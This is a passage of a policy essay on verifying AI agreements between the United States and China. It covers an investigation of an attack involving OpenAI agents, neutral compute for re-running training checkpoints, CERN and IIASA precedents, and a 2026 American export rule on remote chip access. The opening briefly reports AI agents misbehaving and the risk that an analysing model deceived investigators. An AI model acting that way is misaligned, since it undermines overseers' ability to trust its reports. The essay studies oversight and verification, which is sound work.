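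This was still much more than a public relations exercise. OpenAI had planned to give the investigators two days and about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. A treaty inspector could use a similar test to check whether a data centre's declaration was complete.

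The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of that model. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule this out, and it made errors that they did not notice for some time. An inspectorate from a neutral state such as Switzerland would have the same problem. It would need to use an AI system that neither rival had made, or give the same records to an American and a Chinese model and compare their answers.

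METR also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. Any body that needs an invitation will feel some of this pressure. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents from major developers. METR now wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

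A treaty between hostile states requires more than even that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an AI auditing scheme whose highest level includes short-notice inspections and constant monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers consider this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### A trial that would settle more of the argument

Few people are building the tools. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers. According to Baker and colleagues, private donors gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on guarded processors, and expected to add $2 million to $10 million for this and similar hardware in 2025. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia could provide verification, but this is only a proposal. Britain's pilot shows that a middle power can test part of the technology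 with a willing company. There is little public evidence that any middle power has tested a whole system against people trying to cheat, though some governments may be doing so in private.

David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres keep doing permitted work, so governments would have much less to lose by agreeing to a limit.

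A middle power could test the inspection tools by lending a small data centre for a contest. American and Chinese engineers would take turns operating it, and in each round a secret coin toss would decide whether they broke the rule being checked. Inspectors from other countries would then try to tell whether the engineers had broken it. A separate team would try to use the inspection equipment to steal a file planted in the data centre, because a system that leaked models would be useless even if it caught cheating.

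The contest would need many rounds. If the inspectors caught 18 of 20 violations, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To show that they wrongly accuse honest operators less than 1% of the time, the inspectors would need about 300 honest rounds without a mistake. Most of these could be short, and inspectors could judge some from recorded data.

Testing whether inspectors can find hidden chips would require a separate trial. The organisers could let one team divert a few hundred chips from a tracked shipment and see whether and how quickly inspectors noticed. Even a well-funded team would have fewer ways to hide chips than a government does, so the inspectors' success would be weaker evidence than their failure.

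A successful contest would show that the equipment and inspectors could do the job, but not that the United States or China would admit them. To test that, each country could open one older commercial data centre, with no military work or unreleased models, to the same neutral team for three months. If both refused even this after a successful contest, the main obstacle would be political rather than technical.

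## Can compute be held on neutral ground?

An inspector who doubts a data centre's records can ask for some of the computations to be repeated, but both sides must trust the chips used. Neutral compute could provide those chips. People also use the term "neutral compute" for a safety laboratory that rival countries own jointly, and for a pool of computing capacity meant for countries that have little of their own.

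The checking facility could do the most to prevent escalation, because a government with good evidence of what its rival has trained has less reason to assume the worst and speed up its own development. A joint laboratory could develop safety methods that both countries trust, but it would not reveal what either was doing at home. A shared pool of compute would mainly help the countries that used it, though it might ease the rivalry slightly if they no longer had to take sides to get chips.

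### Re-running a sample of a rival's work

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A neutral facility that repeated 1% of a run that size would need 5 × 10^24 operations. With 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would finish in about 14.5 days and could check about 25 such runs a year. The chips would cost $300 million at $30,000 each.

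Yonadav Shavit explains how such a check could work in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He adapts other researchers' method for proving who trained a model. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, and later gives the checker a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that reveals practically nothing about a file but changes if the file does. The checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and the developer brings the files to a "trusted cluster", an isolated set of chips that both sides trust. The chips repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint in each pair to the later one. Hardware introduces small errors, so the result never matches the later checkpoint exactly, and the checker accepts it if the difference is below an agreed tolerance.

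For this, the developer must bring to the cluster:

- the checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes;
- the training data, in the exact order of use;
- the training code, its settings and the random number that started the run.

A 1% sample is more likely to catch a large fraud than a small one. Suppose the checkpoints divide the run into 10,000 segments and the checker repeats 100 of them. If the developer has falsified 2% of the segments, the chance of picking at least one is 87%. If it has falsified only ten segments, perhaps to hide a little forbidden data on biological weapons, the chance is about 10%. With 1,000 longer segments, the checker would repeat only ten, and the chance of catching the 2% fraud would fall to 18%. But using 10,000 checkpoints of ten terabytes each would require the developer to store 100 petabytes until the check.

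These figures also assume that rerunning a false segment always exposes it, which nobody has proved. Researchers have already devised forgeries that the original method fails to detect. A government would be a more dangerous forger, since it could use more computing power on the forgery than the real training took. Shavit suggests making the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what the checkpoints will contain. This is hard to do for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces much of its own training data during training. Checkers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

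Developers would resist mainly because a thief who got these files could run the model and also learn how to train a better one. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the security between the two sides. The checker would supply and operate the chips, so that the model's owner couldn't tamper with the result. The owner would control the area around the chips. It could block radio signals with a metal enclosure, supervise the operators, search them for storage devices as they left, and let out only an agreed amount of information, such as whether the model had passed.

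The owner could prevent leaks more reliably if it knew exactly what the tests would report, but then the tests would not be secret. A neutral operator could help by hiding the checker's tests from the owner and the owner's files from the checker.

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues say small clusters of this kind still have to be built. The host could also misuse the facility. In a year, its 10,000 chips could train a model with about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, a quarter of the number used to train Grok 4, so the United States and China would both want to monitor the host too.

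A smaller facility might be enough. Shavit points out that a developer could answer some of the checker's questions on its own chips, for example by producing extra checkpoints between two that the checker had chosen. The neutral cluster would then only have to confirm the answers. It could also start with safety tests on finished models, which would require the models' weights but not their training data or the methods used to train them. A company might accept the risk of theft for a model already a year old.

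### A laboratory that both countries would own

Advocates of a joint laboratory usually cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, largely because none of them could afford the biggest accelerators alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. During the Cold War, its physicists ran experiments at a Soviet accelerator under a 1967 agreement. But in November 2024 CERN ended its cooperation with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. Swiss neutrality could not prevent this, because CERN's member states made the decision, and most of them are in NATO.

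CERN could publish everything because its discoveries had little immediate commercial or military value. That is much less true of AI, and the leading AI companies can afford their own machines.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is a closer precedent because both superpowers belonged to it. Scientific organisations from 12 countries founded it in October 1972, and Austria gave it a former Habsburg palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Its first director was American and its first council chairman was Soviet. Its researchers worked on problems both blocs shared, such as energy, water and pollution. European governments later used its computer model of acid rain to negotiate limits on sulphur emissions.

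IIASA's members were scientific bodies rather than governments, which helped it keep an American member when the Reagan administration withdrew its support in the early 1980s. The US National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences replaced it, using private money. An AI laboratory would be harder to rescue. IIASA spent most of its money on people, whereas a laboratory with 10,000 chips would need about another $300 million every few years to keep its hardware up to date. There is also little evidence that IIASA changed either superpower's weapons policy, so it is a better precedent for keeping scientists working together than for easing tensions between governments.

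Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ widely. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison in February 2025 for the EU's planned gigafactories, which are meant to make Europe more competitive. At the other extreme, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 a multinational consortium that would be the only laboratory allowed to build the most advanced AI. This would end the race if every country complied, but the United States and China would first have to give up their own leading projects.

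A modest laboratory seems more feasible. American and Chinese researchers could study safety using models whose weights anyone can download, so neither country would have to supply a secret one. They would learn less about the most advanced systems, but their methods would be open to both governments.

Switzerland already has some of what a host would need. In January 2024 its foreign ministry launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) with two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL. Its partners include Data Science Africa, a network of African researchers, and the operators of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. ICAIN gives researchers access to computing and expertise, especially for projects in poorer countries. This makes it closer to a shared pool than to a joint American and Chinese laboratory.

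One of the machines behind ICAIN is Alps, a Swiss supercomputer that opened in September 2024 with more than 10,000 Nvidia processors. Switzerland already runs a machine about as large as the checking facility in the example. But Alps serves scientists, and it was not designed to keep a foreign company's secrets from its own operators.

### Capacity for countries that have little

India's government approved its national AI programme in March 2024, and by late 2025 the programme offered Indian start-ups and researchers about 38,000 processors at subsidised prices. Private companies own the processors and keep them in many separate data centres. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", publicly funded centres where researchers and smaller companies can use supercomputers. Europe's largest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia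 processors.

The Gulf states are building on a larger scale, though most of their capacity is commercial. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity. That November the US Commerce Department allowed two companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

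Most of this capacity is for domestic users or paying customers, so a Kenyan university that wanted to train a model would still need someone to offer it computing time. If India or the EU did so without political conditions, the university would have an alternative to American and Chinese offers. This could slightly ease American and Chinese competition for influence in Africa, but it wouldn't give either country a reason to trust the other's laboratories.

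### The American rule of 16 November 2026

Nearly all of these machines use American-designed chips, which remain subject to American export law after they leave the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) has extended that law to cover remote use of chips in third countries.

One part of the rule applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed multiplied by the size, in bits, of the numbers it works with. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets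 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced" chips, presumably newer and faster ones.

Another part is the licence requirement for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. They join about 40 countries that were already under such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). There is also a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes. The main exemptions are narrow:

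- In the five countries, the exempt companies with an American headquarters or parent must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- In the Emirates, transactions that involve only entities the US has approved in advance are exempt.
- Anywhere, a data centre can serve Chinese companies without a licence if they use the computing only to recommend products or content to their customers.

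The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a 90-day deadline for data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit, which have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Early press reports suggested instead that the five countries had 90 days' grace.

BIS also anticipated some obvious ways round the rule. Splitting the work between linked data centres doesn't avoid it, because their capacity is counted together, and neither does renting through an intermediary. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts using them for Chinese companies.

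China objected the next day. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders left the dispute unresolved when they met in Shenzhen two days later. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027.

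The rule could easily affect a neutral facility. Switzerland, Austria and India are not among the five countries, but 10,000 chips as fast as the H100 would be about 13 times the limit. If re-running a Chinese company's training counts as providing computing "for" that company, the facility would need an American licence. The host could argue that the computing was for the inspectors, but the law firms' accounts of the exemptions do not mention verification. With only 750 chips, the same 1% check would take about 193 days.

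The limit might restrict a joint laboratory less. Switzerland could give Chinese companies about 7% of a machine like Alps before reaching the limit. Chinese universities might not count toward it, since the rule is about companies.

The rule also makes it easier for an American company to test a model in Geneva, because it formally ends the Biden administration's scheme for rationing chips, which would have controlled exports of some models' weights as well. The company would still need Washington's goodwill, because the government has shown with Anthropic's models that it can restrict foreigners' access by other means.

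### Whether a host can promise lasting access

No host can make this promise alone, because American policy changes too often. In January 2025 the Biden administration's scheme let 18 partners of the United States buy chips freely. The list did not include Switzerland, Austria or India, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). By May the Trump administration had abandoned the scheme. In January 2026 it began to judge applications to sell some chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) records.

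Ten months later, the administration restricted remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. A Swiss operator who relied on that advice would now have to reconsider every Chinese customer.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). China could also withdraw, by forbidding its companies to take training data abroad or by restricting the minerals that a host's suppliers need.

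A host can still own the chips outright, guarantee that it won't seize anyone's files, and keep enough spare parts for several years. The chips would continue to work if the United States changed its rules, but the operator might be breaking American law by using them. In ten years, today's AI chips will also probably be too slow for checking new frontier models, whereas the uranium in the international fuel reserve in Kazakhstan will be just as useful as it is now.

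Chinese chips would help with re-running more than with the other two ideas. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the checker supplies the chips, so China would supply those that re-run American training and the United States those that re-run Chinese training. Each government would know that its rival had not designed the chips checking the rival's work, and each could guard its own secrets by controlling the area around the other's chips. A neutral host could run two halls, one with Huawei processors and one with Nvidia's.

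This would create technical problems. Chips of different designs round numbers differently, so repeating American training on Huawei processors would produce larger discrepancies. The checker would have to tolerate them, which would make forgery easier. Engineers would also have to adapt the training code. Washington might also object to the hall with Chinese chips, because in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend processors could breach American export rules.

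Chinese chips are a simpler alternative to American ones for a shared pool, if Huawei can make enough to export. But the countries using the pool would then depend on Beijing, which might also attach conditions.

A licence that both powers agreed to would be more useful. The conditions BIS set in January 2026 for chip sales to China are a rough model. According to the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must test every shipment, the volume of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote use. A licence for a neutral facility could fix the number of chips, the permitted work and who may enter. It could run for five years and require six months' notice to cancel, long enough for about 12 more checks. In return, Beijing could promise not to punish the host or its suppliers.

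Neither government can reliably bind its successors, but each would lose something by cancelling the arrangement. If Washington closed the hall where Chinese models are checked, Beijing would close the one where American models are checked, and neither could check the other's models. Washington would lose little by cutting off a shared pool for poorer countries. The re-running facility is therefore easier to protect from export law than the pool, even though it handles far more sensitive material.

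BIS is accepting public comments on its rule until 19 January 2027. Switzerland or another possible host could submit a comment requesting an exemption for facilities that verify compliance with AI agreements, provided they stay under a size limit and have both American and Chinese observers. An exemption would not commit the United States or China to using such a facility, but it would let a host start planning one without uncertainty over whether its first Chinese model would need a licence.
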